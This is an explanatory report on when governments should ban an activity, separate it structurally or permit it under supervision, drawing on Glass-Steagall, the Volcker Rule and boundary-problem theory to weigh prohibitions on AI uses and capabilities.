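# When to Prohibit Uses of AI Outright Instead of Managing Their Risks

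## What a ban, a separation and a managed permission are

The main ways governments control a dangerous activity are to forbid it, force it into a separate institution, or allow it under supervision. Financial regulators have tried all three over the past ninety years on banks, traders and the markets for particular contracts. Lawmakers now face the same choice over artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, forbids a short list of AI practices and allows a longer list of "high-risk" systems if the companies behind them manage the risks. People who want more bans think no safeguard could make some uses acceptable. Their opponents reply that a ban also blocks good uses and often just moves the activity elsewhere.

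A ban, or prohibition, is a rule that forbids an activity whatever precautions people take. For example, a passenger may not smoke on an airliner, even with an ashtray and a fire blanket. A structural separation allows two activities but forbids one firm, or one legal entity, to do both. For example, one person may teach learner drivers and another may examine them, but an instructor who examined their own pupils would have a reason to pass them. A managed permission allows an activity on conditions such as testing, capital, reporting or supervision. For example, a restaurant may serve the public if it follows a hygiene code and admits inspectors.

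Separation is the least familiar of these outside finance. It is meant for activities that can be harmful together even though neither is harmful alone. Credit rating agencies grade the safety of bonds, and some also advise the companies that issue them. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a report that the economist Charles Goodhart co-wrote during the financial crisis that began in 2007, favoured a legal split between the two businesses. An agency that has just advised a client on how to design a bond to earn a given rating is unlikely to refuse that rating.

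Managed permission requires the most from the regulator. According to *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025), which draws on the legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, the regulator must decide who is at risk and how much risk is tolerable, assess the risk, sort firms or products into categories, and link its staff and powers to those categories. If the regulator cannot do one of these jobs, the permission may still exist formally, but the regulator does very little to manage the risk.

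In practice the three kinds of rule form a scale. Few bans are total. Under the AI Act, as Fry's list shows, an employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Permissions usually include some prohibitions. Goodhart and his co-authors wanted banks to face harsher sanctions as their capital fell, until a bank had to make up the shortfall or close. They also thought that central banks might cap mortgages at a level such as 90 percent of a house's value, which would ban larger loans while still permitting mortgage lending. A separation falls between a ban and a permission because it is a ban only for firms that want to do both activities.

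The two ends of the scale still differ in whether a firm can make its conduct lawful by taking more care. It can under a managed permission but not under a ban. The medical exemption for emotion recognition does not turn the ban into a permission. The exemption depends on the purpose of the use, so an ordinary employer cannot qualify by testing its software more thoroughly.

### Rules and standards

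Lawmakers can write any of these controls as a bright-line rule or as a standard. A bright-line rule fixes in advance what is forbidden ("no driving above 55 miles an hour"). A standard ("no driving at an unreasonable speed") leaves a court or an official to decide afterwards what the words require in a particular case. Most later writers on this choice start from the economic analysis in Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992).

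Somebody has to work out what the law requires, and the question is when. With a rule, the legislature or agency does the work once, before anyone acts. With a standard, each person who wants to comply has to guess or pay a lawyer, and each court has to do the work again. So rules cost more to make and standards cost more to use. Suppose that writing a rule costs an extra amount D, and that each decision under a standard costs an extra amount s in advice and adjudication. With n decisions, the rule is cheaper when

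n × s > D.

In an invented example, the research behind a rule costs $2 million more than enacting the words "reasonable care", and firms spend $1,000 more on advice for each decision under the standard. The rule then recovers its extra cost after 2,000 decisions. Rules therefore suit conduct that is common and much the same each time, while standards suit conduct that is rare or varied. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires, so a rule may change behaviour where a standard of identical content would leave people guessing.

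Rules are often criticised for fitting badly. A 55 mph limit stops a careful driver from going faster on an empty road at dawn, which is over-inclusion, and allows someone to drive at 54 in thick fog, which is under-inclusion. Over-inclusion makes people give up harmless or useful activity and put resources into getting round the rule. Under-inclusion lets harm continue, and the harm grows if people who would have broken the rule learn to stay just outside its reach. Kaplow (2012) argues in *General Characteristics of Rules* that bad fit comes from how coarsely the law distinguishes one act from another, and has little to do with whether it does so before or after people act. A legislature could write a rule with different limits for fog, darkness and traffic, and a judge could apply a standard crudely. More detail reduces both kinds of error, but makes the law harder to write and to read.

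A ban doesn't have to be a bright-line rule, although people often use the terms interchangeably. The AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques is a standard, because it applies where they cause "significant harm" and somebody will have to decide case by case what that covers. The minimum capital ratio for banks is a bright-line rule, but it is part of a managed permission.

Kaplow's calculation also leaves out politics, which may matter more than legal fees. Supervisors who have discretion must use it against profitable firms with friends in government. Goodhart and his co-authors preferred bright-line rules for bank regulation because discretion is hard to use in a boom, when restraint is unpopular. They thought the more opposition a measure was likely to meet, the stronger the case for fixing its rules in advance. They made an exception for bankers' pay, where they saw little alternative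 to judgement.

### The boundary problem

Every rule that covers some activities and not others creates a boundary problem. Goodhart (2008) gave the problem this name in finance, in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation*. It is difficult to tell forbidden activity from permitted activity, and activity tends to move to the permitted side. Goodhart was mostly concerned with this movement.

An appendix to *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* explains how the boundary between regulated and unregulated firms can make both booms and crashes worse. Effective regulation stops firms from doing what they would most like to do, so it usually lowers their profits. Returns then look better outside the regulated sector, and customers and capital move there. Regulated firms also open connected businesses outside the boundary, as commercial banks did before 2007 when they set up investment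 vehicles and hedge funds that did not count as part of the bank. In a crisis, frightened creditors move their money from the unprotected sector to the protected one, and the unprotected firms have to sell assets at fire-sale prices.

In the appendix, Goodhart applies the argument to a proposal that resembles a ban. Some economists want a class of "narrow banks" that may hold only safe, liquid assets, with government protection only for their depositors. Narrow banks would earn less and pay less interest, so the other banks would outgrow them and provide most of the economy's credit. Goodhart gives four objections to forbidding those other banks to handle payments. First, once enough voters have money in an institution, they will demand protection for it and get it, as investors in American money market funds did. Second, the prohibition is illiberal. Third, firms can often get round it,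 for instance by sending their payments through an allied narrow bank. Fourth, the authorities care about more than payments and small depositors. The investment bank Bear Stearns had no small depositors, but its troubles still alarmed them. Even so, he allows that legal prohibitions may sometimes help to enforce a boundary.

In Britain in the early 1970s, for example, controls on the main banks helped push much property lending to smaller "fringe banks" beyond the regulators' reach. When the property market collapsed in the autumn of 1973, the fringe banks collapsed with it, and the Bank of England organised a "Lifeboat" to rescue the better ones. Parliament then passed the Banking Act of 1979, which extended regulation to all banks.

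Displacement is the move of an activity to people, places or products that a rule does not cover. Whether it is a failure depends on what the rule is for. When foreign banks financed Canary Wharf, the huge London office project, British regulators were relieved, because their job was to keep British banks out of trouble. A regulator protecting particular institutions can accept a good deal of displacement, but a government that forbids something because of the harm to its victims cannot, since they are no better off when someone else does it.

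The appendix offers partial remedies. Regulators can draw the line where the things on either side are poor substitutes for each other, so that few people will cross it. They can also make the rule take effect only when it matters most, which lowers the reward for avoiding it. Size thresholds help keep firms small enough to fail safely, though activity tends to cluster just below them.

### Regulation and avoidance as a cycle

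Goodhart's account is mostly about where activity goes, while Edward Kane, an economist at Boston College, was more interested in what happens next. In *Good Intentions and Unintended Evil*, a lecture published in 1977, Kane observed that economists had long explained how markets wear down economic power but had paid less attention to how markets counteract political power. He developed this observation into what he called the regulatory dialectic, and *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking* (Kane 2013) sets out its moves.

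The regulator imposes or changes a rule that burdens some people. Those people quickly and inventively lobby to soften the rule and look for ways around it. The regulator eventually notices and writes new rules, usually after a long time. The new rules impose new burdens, and the process starts again. Kane sees no point at which it settles down.

Kane's best example is deposit insurance. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the American agency that repays customers of failed banks, covers each depositor only up to a limit. A company called Promontory built a network that splits a large deposit into pieces below the limit and swaps them among member banks, so that a single customer can have as much as $50 million insured. More than 3,000 institutions belonged at Kane's last count. No member broke any rule, but the limit no longer constrained depositors much. Kane also thinks that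 an innovation used this widely acquires something like squatters' rights, because the authorities are reluctant to undo what so many people rely on.

Kane separates avoidance, which obeys the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose, from evasion, which is plain disobedience. The distinction matters less than he suggests for judging whether a ban works. For that, it is more useful to define evasion broadly, as carrying on the forbidden activity either in secret or openly under a new label. Regulators still cannot treat the two alike. A parent can punish a child for using an obnoxious loophole as if the child had broken the rule, but officials in a democracy mostly cannot, because courts protect people who stay within the wording and voters can remove the officials. This is an argument for standards that Kaplow's cost comparison does not bring out. Under a bright-line rule, people know exactly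 what they can do without being punished, whereas a court applying a standard can look at what the defendant was really doing.

Whoever adapts faster gets ahead in this cycle. Kane (1981), in *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, proposed that bank managers adapt better than the agencies that supervise them. When conditions change fast, firms respond sooner than regulators, and innovation can overwhelm the rules. Kane's 2013 paper argues that regulators are always behind and that shadow banking can never disappear. Goodhart accepts much of this mechanism but concludes, more mildly, that any effective regulation comes with boundary problems, which sensible design can reduce. He notes that if nobody is trying to get around a rule, it may not be having any effect.

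The cycle can also cause erosion, the weakening of a rule over time through interpretation, exemptions, raised thresholds or repeal. Lobbying can bring this about with little attention from outside the industry.

### How prohibitions on AI vary

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt so far to sort AI rules into kinds. The researchers read the laws, bills, guidelines and strategies of nineteen states and the European Union, none of which is home to a developer of the most advanced models. They found 127 provisions that prohibit something about general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks, and sorted them first by target.

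| Target | What the prohibition covers | What enforcing it calls for | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | What a system can do, however people use it | Testing before release | 24 |
| Use | A particular application or setting, whatever the system can do | Policing of conduct | 90 |
| Outcome | A specified harmful result, whatever anyone intended | Incident reports and liability | 13 |

The typology also sorts measures by form. An absolute ban has no exceptions. A conditional ban applies, or is lifted, in stated circumstances. A moratorium suspends an activity for a time, and a restriction limits an activity without banning it. Ninety percent of the EU's prohibitions are conditional, so they are less strict than absolute bans. The typology does not include structural separation.

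Schwab and colleagues also recorded whether each text specifies a way to detect breaches. Of the 39 absolute bans, 27 specify none, a much higher share than among conditional bans. This seems to be because legislators and ethics bodies tend to put absolute bans in criminal statutes and charters, which rely on complaints and ordinary policing, while conditional bans usually belong to regulatory systems that already have supervisors. The count covers only wording, so it doesn't show how often anyone catches a breach in practice. It also gives a clause in a non-binding guideline the same weight as an article of a statute, and leaves out the United States, China and all military uses. Still, it is a reason not to assume that stricter wording brings stricter control.

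Only about a fifth of capability bans are binding, compared with about half of the bans on uses. None of the 127 prohibitions defines the level of capability at which it takes effect, so a regulator enforcing a capability ban would not know what to test for.

### What finance can and cannot show

It is an empirical question when banning an activity works better than allowing it on conditions. The comparison must include the useful activity lost, the activity that moves elsewhere, and the weakening of the rule over the years. Finance has the longest record, because its rules have lasted long enough for people to find ways around them and for governments to change their minds.

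Finance is an imperfect analogy for AI, though. Banks lose money, which supervisors can count, and there are long records of past losses to work from. Fry argues that with some AI technologies, nobody can calculate the probability or the size of the harm. If managed permission has struggled even in finance, where losses can be measured, that is a reason to worry about relying on it for AI. Its successes in finance are weaker evidence that it would work for AI.

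Banks also need a licence, which a supervisor can threaten to take away. Most of the governments that Schwab and colleagues studied deal with companies they "cannot license or tax". Financial bans that failed despite licensing are therefore a bad sign for AI bans aimed at distant developers. They are less discouraging for bans on police forces or schools, which the government already controls.

Kane wrote in 1981 about inflation and the computers of the 1970s, and he already thought that regulators were falling behind. Some of the financial rules took decades to lose their effect, but AI developers release new models within months of one another, so a rule about AI may have much less time before the activity it covers changes into something else.

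## The Glass-Steagall separation of commercial and investment banking

From 1933 to 1999, American law kept commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, apart from investment banks, which raise money for companies by selling their shares and bonds. Four sections of the Banking Act of 1933, commonly called the Glass-Steagall Act, did this. The Act was a structural separation, so both businesses stayed legal.

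Congress separated commercial from investment banking after the stock market crash of 1929 and the waves of bank failures that followed. At the time, Ferdinand Pecora, chief counsel to the Senate's banking committee, was investigating what banks had done during the boom. *The Glass-Steagall Act* (2016), a Congressional Research Service report, summarises the findings. Large commercial banks had set up affiliated companies to deal in securities. When depositors asked for impartial investment advice, the banks sent them to these affiliates, which sold them securities that the affiliates wanted to get rid of. The affiliates also speculated in their parent banks' shares and joined schemes to manipulate prices.

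Critics also worried about underwriting, which means buying a new issue of shares or bonds from a company and reselling it to investors. If a bank knew that one of its borrowers was in trouble, it could underwrite the borrower's bonds, sell them to the public, and have the borrower repay the bank's loan with the proceeds.

The four sections worked as follows:

- Section 16 barred banks from underwriting or dealing in securities, apart from a list of "bank-eligible" ones such as US government bonds.
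- Section 20 barred banks in the Federal Reserve System from affiliating with any company "engaged principally" in underwriting or distributing securities.
- Section 21 barred securities firms from taking deposits "to any extent whatever".
- Section 32 barred those banks from sharing officers or directors with firms "primarily engaged" in securities.

J.P. Morgan & Co., which had been both a lender and a securities house, had to split into two firms with separate boards and managers. J.P. Morgan Jr. kept the commercial bank and the family name, while other partners and employees left to set up Morgan Stanley. The Act did not limit the size of either firm, and J.P. Morgan could still lend to a company whose bonds Morgan Stanley was selling, as long as the two firms were not affiliated. The Act also had gaps from the start. A paper from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that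 the Act did not stop banks from underwriting corporate securities issued abroad, and that banks became major underwriters there.

### How the wall wore away

The separation mostly held for about thirty years, until inflation weakened it. Another part of the 1933 Act capped the interest that banks could pay on deposits. In the 1970s market interest rates rose far above the cap, and savers moved their money into money market funds run by securities firms. Large companies began to borrow by selling short-term debt, known as commercial paper, instead of taking bank loans. Goodhart's boundary problem predicts this kind of shift. The banks were losing both savers and borrowers, so they asked their regulators for permission to do more securities work. The regulators had some reason to agree because they were responsible for the health of banks.

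The courts left regulators room to interpret the Act. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had allowed them to sell pooled investment funds that closely resembled mutual funds. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled against the OCC, which had not explained how its decision fitted the Act. But the Court also said that judges should give great weight to a regulator's reasonable reading of the law. After that, the OCC and the Federal Reserve attached long legal arguments to their approvals, and the courts upheld most of the approvals.

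Some of these approvals led to others. In 1994 the OCC let banks deal in swaps whose payments followed share prices, although banks could not invest in the shares themselves. In 2000 it let them buy some shares to hedge such swaps. Section 16 was still in force in 2000 and remains so today.

The largest loophole was in section 20, where Congress had left the phrase "engaged principally" undefined. The Fed had to interpret it around the start of 1987, when Bankers Trust wanted a subsidiary to place commercial paper with investors. Bankers Trust argued that "principally" meant "chiefly", which would have let a subsidiary do up to half its business in securities that banks themselves could not underwrite. The Fed's Board read it as "substantially", which required a lower limit, and later set out its reasoning in *Revenue Limit on Bank-Ineligible Activities of Subsidiaries of Bank Holding Companies*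 (1996). It decided that an activity was not substantial if it brought in no more than 5 to 10 percent of the subsidiary's gross revenue, and set the first limit at 5 percent. The Board approved the main order in April 1987 by three votes to two, with its chairman, Paul Volcker, voting against.

The securities firms' trade association sued. In *Securities Industry Association v. Board of Governors of Federal Reserve System* (1988), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, found the wording ambiguous and the Fed's reading reasonable. It struck down only a second limit, on the subsidiary's share of each market, because Congress had been worried about banks' solvency, which a cap on market share did nothing more to protect.

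### How the revenue test worked

The Fed divided the subsidiary's revenue from "ineligible" securities, the ones a bank could not underwrite itself, by its total revenue, and averaged the result over two years. Revenue from government bonds counted in the total but not towards the limit. If E is a subsidiary's revenue from permitted business and L is the limit, the most it could earn from ineligible securities was

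E × L / (1 − L).

The table applies this to an invented subsidiary that earns $900 million a year from permitted business.

| Year decided | Limit | Ineligible revenue allowed | Ineligible securities covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 5% | $47 million | Commercial paper, some municipal bonds, mortgage-backed securities |
| 1989 | 10% | $100 million | Corporate bonds and shares as well, for some subsidiaries |
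| 1996 | 25% | $300 million | The same |

Raising the limit on ineligible revenue from 10 to 25 percent tripled the ineligible business a subsidiary could do for a given amount of eligible business. A subsidiary could also do more ineligible business by expanding its trading in government bonds, which counted as eligible. Most of the banks that applied in 1987 already had a subsidiary trading them. Chase Manhattan did not, and it applied for permission to start that business too. Without it, Chase would have had almost no eligible revenue, so the limit would have allowed it almost no ineligible business.

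Revenue was a rough measure of activity. In the early 1990s, changes in interest rates cut what some subsidiaries earned on their government bonds, so the ineligible share of their revenue rose even though their mix of business had not changed. In 1993 the Fed let subsidiaries adjust for this, but only five did, because the systems this required were expensive and complicated.

The Fed also put "firewalls" between each subsidiary and its sister bank (Kwan 1997, *Cracking the Glass-Steagall Barriers*). The bank could not lend to support securities the subsidiary was underwriting, or to help customers buy them. The two could not share staff or sell each other's services, and the subsidiary could not see all of the bank's customer records. These rules dealt with the abuses in Pecora's report more directly than the revenue limit did.

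The Fed loosened both protections quickly in 1996. According to American Banker's *It Was a Most Remarkable Year*, it first let subsidiaries stop counting some securities earnings toward the revenue cap. In October it relaxed the firewalls on shared officers, joint marketing and some transactions between the bank and the subsidiary. In December it raised the cap from 10 to 25 percent. Kwan noted that the most active subsidiaries had been close to the old cap, and that a bank could now consider buying an established securities firm instead of building one from scratch. The Fed removed most of the remaining firewalls in 1997.

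In April 1998 Citicorp, a bank holding company, and Travelers, an insurance and securities group, announced that they would merge as Citigroup. The law gave a new bank holding company at least two years to sell businesses it could not keep, so the merged company had time to see whether Congress would change the rules. In November 1999 Congress passed the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which repealed sections 20 and 32. One group could now own both a bank and a securities firm, but sections 16 and 21 remained in force, so the two still had to be separate companies. Other laws limited the dealings between them.

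### Why the Fed could move the wall

Congress had written a standard, "engaged principally", and left others to apply it. The Fed turned the standard into a bright-line percentage limit. Congress would have needed a new law to alter section 20, but the Board could change the percentage by publishing a notice. In 1987 it had treated anything above 10 percent as substantial. By the end of 1996 it had concluded that 25 percent was acceptable, although section 20 had not changed.

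The Fed cited its nine years of supervising these subsidiaries. It also argued that the test had become stricter than intended because underwriting shares and riskier bonds earned higher fees than the business it had approved in 1987, so the same amount of work used up more of the limit. That is a fair point about measurement, but the Fed itself had let the subsidiaries into the better-paid business in 1989, and that earlier relaxation helped to justify this one.

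The Fed kept some independence from the banks. The Board picked a stricter meaning of "principally" than the banks had asked for, and started at the bottom of its own range. It also had a good argument that section 20 permitted some securities business, since a ban on being "engaged principally" in that business is narrower than a ban on doing it at all. Still, the process tended towards looser limits, because banks applied for more freedom and each approval became the starting point for the next application. The main opponents were the securities firms, which were protecting their own market. Of the 42 comments on the 1996 proposal, 34 were in favour, and most of the 42 came from banks and their trade groups. The securities firms also warned that banks would lose interest in supporting a new law if the Fed gave them most of what they wanted by regulation. The Fed replied that it had put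 off its review in the hope that Congress would act first.

Section 21 of the same Act forbade securities firms to take deposits "to any extent whatever". That wording leaves regulators no percentage to set, and the ban is still in force. Congress used the same phrase in August 1987, when it temporarily stopped regulators from approving new securities powers for bank affiliates. That moratorium ended in March 1988, and the Fed's approvals resumed. The comparison is imperfect because securities firms could attract savers through money market funds and so had less need to challenge section 21. Even so, it suggests that a separation lasts longer when the law leaves the regulator no quantity to adjust. American regulators may have less freedom now than the Fed had, because in 2024 the Supreme Court abandoned its general doctrine that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an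 ambiguous law.

### Were the banks selling bad securities?

In its 1996 notice, the Fed cited research suggesting that Congress might have been wrong in 1933 about the abuses. The best-known study is *Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?* (Kroszner and Rajan, 1994). If banks had been unloading bad loans on the public, the bonds they underwrote should have defaulted more often than similar bonds underwritten by independent investment banks.

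Drucker and Puri's 2006 survey, *Banks in Capital Markets*, describes Kroszner and Rajan's test, which used industrial bonds issued in the first quarter of each year from 1921 to 1929. They formed 121 pairs, each matching a bond underwritten by a bank affiliate with one underwritten by an investment bank. The bonds in each pair had the same credit rating, a similar size and maturity, and issue dates within six months of each other. By 1940, 32 percent of the investment banks' bonds had defaulted, against 23 percent of the affiliates' bonds. Measured by value, the figures were 28 and 11 percent. The gap was large among riskier bonds, where a dishonest bank would have had the most to hide, and insignificant among safer ones.

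Kroszner and Rajan's explanation is that investors knew about the conflict of interest and were wary of doubtful bonds from banks, so banks could sell only good ones. Their later paper, *Organization Structure and Credibility* (1995), found that banks got better prices when they kept underwriting more separate from lending. Some banks had therefore partly separated the two before Congress required it.

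Pecora's evidence may have been unrepresentative, too. In research that Drucker and Puri summarise, Puri found that securities underwritten by the two banks at the centre of the hearings had much higher default rates than those underwritten by other banks. This weakens the idea that bank underwriting was generally a way of cheating the public, but it doesn't mean that the abuses were invented. Average default rates cannot show whether particular depositors got dishonest advice, and they have no bearing on share manipulation.

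Focarelli, Marques-Ibanez and Pozzolo (2011) found a different result for the 1990s. *Are universal banks better underwriters?*, their European Central Bank working paper, studied about 4,000 corporate debt securities sold while the Fed was loosening the limits. Securities underwritten by the banks' section 20 subsidiaries were more likely to default than those underwritten by investment houses. The difference was greatest for riskier issues, for issues where competition was strongest, and in the subsidiaries' first years in the market.

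*Conflicts of Interest in Financial Markets*, an earlier study by two of the same economists, Focarelli and Pozzolo, counted defaults from 2000 to 2002 among more than 5,000 bonds issued between 1991 and 1999. On average, bonds underwritten by bank subsidiaries and by investment houses were equally likely to default. Among bonds rated below investment grade, 10.9 percent of the subsidiaries' issues defaulted, against 6.7 percent of the investment houses' issues. But the subsidiaries had underwritten only 183 such bonds, so the finding depends on about 20 defaults. The study also found no difference between the early and late 1990s, whereas the 2011 paper found that the problem was worse at the start.

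The 1920s and 1990s results can both be right. By the late 1980s, banks had been out of corporate underwriting for half a century. Focarelli and colleagues suggest that banks may have been inexperienced, and may have accepted weaker borrowers or underpriced risk to win clients from established firms. According to the Congressional Research Service, the researchers found no evidence of the self-dealing that Pecora had described.

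The firewalls may also have contributed. A bank's main advantage as an underwriter is what it learns about a company by lending to it, and the Fed's rules restricted how much of that information could reach the subsidiary. Rules meant to prevent conflicts of interest may therefore have made the subsidiaries worse judges of risk. There is some evidence against this. A study of bonds issued from 1993 to 1995, which Drucker and Puri also describe, found that investors accepted lower interest on low-rated bonds when the underwriter's parent bank had lent to the company. Investors evidently valued the lending relationship even with the firewalls in place.

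The two default studies also cover different slumps. Bonds issued in the 1920s went through the Great Depression, while those issued in the 1990s went through a much milder recession. How cautious a group of banks looks can depend on which slump its bonds went through.

### The dispute over 2008

The financial crisis came less than ten years after the repeal, and many people blamed the repeal. Thomas Hoenig, then vice chairman of the FDIC, argued that it had let the win-or-lose culture of securities trading replace the caution of commercial banking inside government-protected firms. The writer James Lardner accepted that Glass-Steagall had permitted much of what went wrong, but thought commercial banks had made the crisis worse by dealing in swaps and other derivatives. However, the OCC had approved much of the banks' derivatives business before 1999, under a section that Congress never repealed.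 Lardner's complaint is therefore mostly about how regulators read the Act, and restoring the repealed sections would not address it.

The main counterargument is that the Act had never covered the activities at the centre of the crisis, none of which required a bank and a securities firm to have the same owner. Banks lost heavily on making and holding home mortgages, which was ordinary commercial banking. Congress had also permitted them to hold securities backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies. Lenders that were not banks could make bad mortgages and sell them to investment banks, which could package them and sell them on to pension funds.

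Several of the firms that failed or nearly failed were also outside the Act's reach. Bear Stearns was an investment bank without a commercial bank, and AIG was an insurer. In September 2008 the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund, lost money on a securities firm's debt, and its shares fell below their usual one dollar. Investors then pulled their money out of other funds until the Treasury offered insurance. Glass-Steagall included nothing to stop such a run, and it had never limited the risks that investment banks took on their own account.

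Mahon, in *Financial Services Modernization Act of 1999 (Gramm-Leach-Bliley)*, a history for the Federal Reserve, adds that before the crisis most of the big Wall Street investment banks had not used their new freedom to combine with commercial banks. Some did so during it. JPMorgan bought Bear Stearns, and Morgan Stanley, which was created as a result of the 1933 Act, became a bank holding company. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed at the time, later argued that the old law would have blocked some of these rescues.

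International comparisons don't settle the matter. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Keith Hennessey*, Hennessey (2011), a member of the official American inquiry, objected to explanations based on American deregulation because Europe had a credit bubble too. But many European countries had never separated the two kinds of banking, so a supporter of Glass-Steagall could count Europe as evidence for it. Canada is harder for that supporter to explain, since its banks faced no such separation and came through the crisis much better than American banks did. American history doesn't settle the matter either. Bank runs became far rarer after 1933, but the law that separated the banks also created federal deposit insurance, which gave depositors a more direct reason to stay calm.

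Combining the two businesses may have made each bank safer and the system more fragile. *Banks in the Securities Business* (2005), a working paper from the Philadelphia Fed, found that between 1985 and 1999 the banking groups that had entered investment banking had lower total risk, but that groups with section 20 subsidiaries were more exposed to movements in the whole market. Diversification helps a bank most when its businesses do badly at different times, and much less in a general crisis, when every bank is losing money.

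The Congressional Research Service concluded that ending the affiliation limits probably was not the main cause of the housing bubble or of the growth in private mortgage securities, and the evidence supports that. It left open the weaker claim that newly combined banks lowered their standards as they chased market share. Focarelli and colleagues provide some support for this claim, though they studied corporate debt in the 1990s and the losses in 2008 came mainly from mortgages. Congress did not restore sections 20 and 32 after the crisis. In 2010 it passed a narrower restriction, the Volcker Rule, which stops banks and their affiliates from trading securities for their own profit but still lets them trade for customers.

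## The Volcker Rule against banks trading for their own profit

The Volcker Rule bars banks from proprietary trading, which means buying and selling securities to profit from changes in their prices. As Fed chair in 1987, Paul Volcker voted against loosening the Glass-Steagall limits. After the financial crisis he led the campaign for a new restriction, and Congress enacted it as section 619 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

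The main argument for the Volcker Rule was about deposit insurance. Banks can borrow cheaply because the government stands behind their deposits and the Fed will lend to them in an emergency. If a bank bets with that money, its owners keep the winnings, but taxpayers may have to cover a very large loss. Falato, Iercosan and Zikes note in *Banks as Regulated Traders* (2021) that, in theory, regulators can counter this incentive to take risks by either requiring more capital or restricting what a bank may hold. Congress used both approaches. It banned proprietary trading by banks and their affiliates, but let large nonbank financial companies supervised by the Fed continue, subject to extra capital requirements and limits on size.

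The Volcker Rule, usually called a ban, is a structural separation, because a hedge fund with no bank in its group can trade as it likes. It is stricter than what Congress left of Glass-Steagall in 1999, since a bank cannot make the trading lawful by moving it to a sister company. It is also harder to check, because Section 16 of the 1933 Glass-Steagall Act depends on the type of security, which a clerk could compare with a list, while the Volcker Rule depends on why the bank bought the security, which the record of the purchase does not show.

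### The ban and its exemptions

The ban in the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions on proprietary trading and certain relationships with hedge funds* takes up only a few lines. It bars a "banking entity" from proprietary trading and from owning or sponsoring a hedge fund or a private equity fund. Without the second part, a bank could have invested in a fund that made the same bets.

Much of the rest concerns exemptions. Four of them matter most:

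- **Market making.** A dealer buys from customers who want to sell and sells to customers who want to buy, and holds a stock of securities in between.
- **Underwriting.** The bank sells new issues for companies.
- **Hedging.** The bank takes a position to reduce a specific risk that it already has.
- **Government debt.** The bank may trade bonds of the US government, its agencies, the government-sponsored mortgage companies, states and cities for any reason.

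Banks may also trade on behalf of customers, and foreign banks may trade for themselves outside the United States. A bank may run a hedge fund for its clients, but after the first year it may own no more than 3 percent of the fund. Its stakes in all such funds together may not exceed 3 percent of its core capital, and the funds cannot use the bank's name.

Congress anticipated some abuse of these exemptions, so none of them covers a trade that creates a material conflict of interest with customers, heavily exposes the bank to high-risk assets, or threatens the bank or the financial system. If a regulator has reasonable cause to believe that a bank is using an exemption to evade the ban, the regulator must order the bank to stop. Hedging was an obvious worry because JPMorgan lost billions in 2012 on trades it had presented as hedges.

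Congress left the details to five agencies: the Fed, the OCC, the FDIC, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Their proposal of November 2011 drew 18,000 comment letters, and they did not finish the rules until December 2013. The OCC's *Text of the Final Common Rules* (2013) has one section on the trading ban, three on permitted trading, and one on the limits on it. The rules took effect in April 2014, and banks had until July 2015, five years after Congress passed the Act, to comply fully.

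### One bond, four purposes

Suppose a bank buys $20 million of a manufacturing company's bonds. The purchase is legal or illegal depending on why the bank made it.

| Why the bank buys the bonds | Status |
|---|---|
| A pension fund wants to sell them, and the bank expects other customers to buy them within weeks | Legal, as market making |
| The manufacturer is issuing them and has hired the bank to sell them to investors | Legal, as underwriting |
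| The bank has promised a client the return on these bonds and needs to offset that promise | Legal, as hedging |
| A trader expects the price to rise within weeks and wants the profit | Illegal |

The bonds and the price are the same in each row, so if the manufacturer defaults the next morning, the bank loses as much on the pension fund's bonds as on the trader's. The purchase in the last row would also have been legal if the trader had bet on US Treasury bonds instead.

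Volcker told a Senate hearing in February 2010 that proprietary trading was like pornography, because "you know it when you see it". That is an unusually loose standard. Congress instead gave supervisors something they could measure, by requiring that a market-making position be "designed not to exceed the reasonably expected near term demands" of customers.

In the example, suppose customers have been buying about $10 million of these and similar bonds from the bank each week, and the bank usually takes about three weeks to sell what it buys. The bank can then justify holding roughly 3 × $10 million, or $30 million, of the bonds. The pension fund's $20 million is within that amount. If the trader then buys another $60 million from other dealers, the bank holds $80 million, or eight weeks of sales. To justify that, it would need a reason to expect unusual demand, such as a large investor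 who had asked for the bonds.

This works well against a trader who buys far too much, but does much less about one who stays within the limit. A trader who likes the manufacturer can keep the stock near $30 million, and one who dislikes it can keep the stock near $5 million. Both are making small bets while looking like market makers.

Supervisors also look at how a trading desk makes its money. A market maker earns mainly from the gap between its buying and selling prices, and should earn it whether the market rises or falls. If a desk's profits rise and fall with the market, it is probably betting on the market's direction. Falato and colleagues, who spoke to several of the agencies, report that supervisors monitor this sensitivity, along with risk limits that the banks set for themselves. For underwriting, the rule text in Deloitte's *Subpart B* also requires that pay not reward prohibited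 trading.

### Whether banks took less risk

Falato and colleagues, three economists at the Federal Reserve, applied much the same idea to the banks as a group. They had confidential data on the weekly trading profits of 13 American banks from January 2013 to June 2017. These banks held about 90 percent of all the trading assets in the banking sector. The economists estimated how far the profits moved with share prices, interest rates, credit risk, the dollar and commodity prices. For share prices alone, their equation comes down to

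profit = β × R + γ × V × R + everything else.

R is the stock market's return that week, and V is 0 before April 2014 and 1 afterwards. The banks' exposure to share prices was β before the rule took effect and β + γ after it. Falato and colleagues found that β was positive and γ was negative and about the same size, so the exposure fell to roughly zero.

In a week when share prices fell by 2 percent, the change saved a bank about 14 percent of its value at risk, the loss it should exceed only about one time in a hundred. The average bank's weekly value at risk was $73 million, so it saved about $10 million. It was as if the 13 banks together had sold between $9 billion and $13 billion of shares, depending on how the economists scaled the profits. The higher figure is about a quarter of the capital that the banks had to hold against trading losses. Before the rule, 11 of the 13 banks had been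 exposed to the stock market in this way. The exposure wasn't confined to share-trading desks, since profits on bonds had moved with the stock market too.

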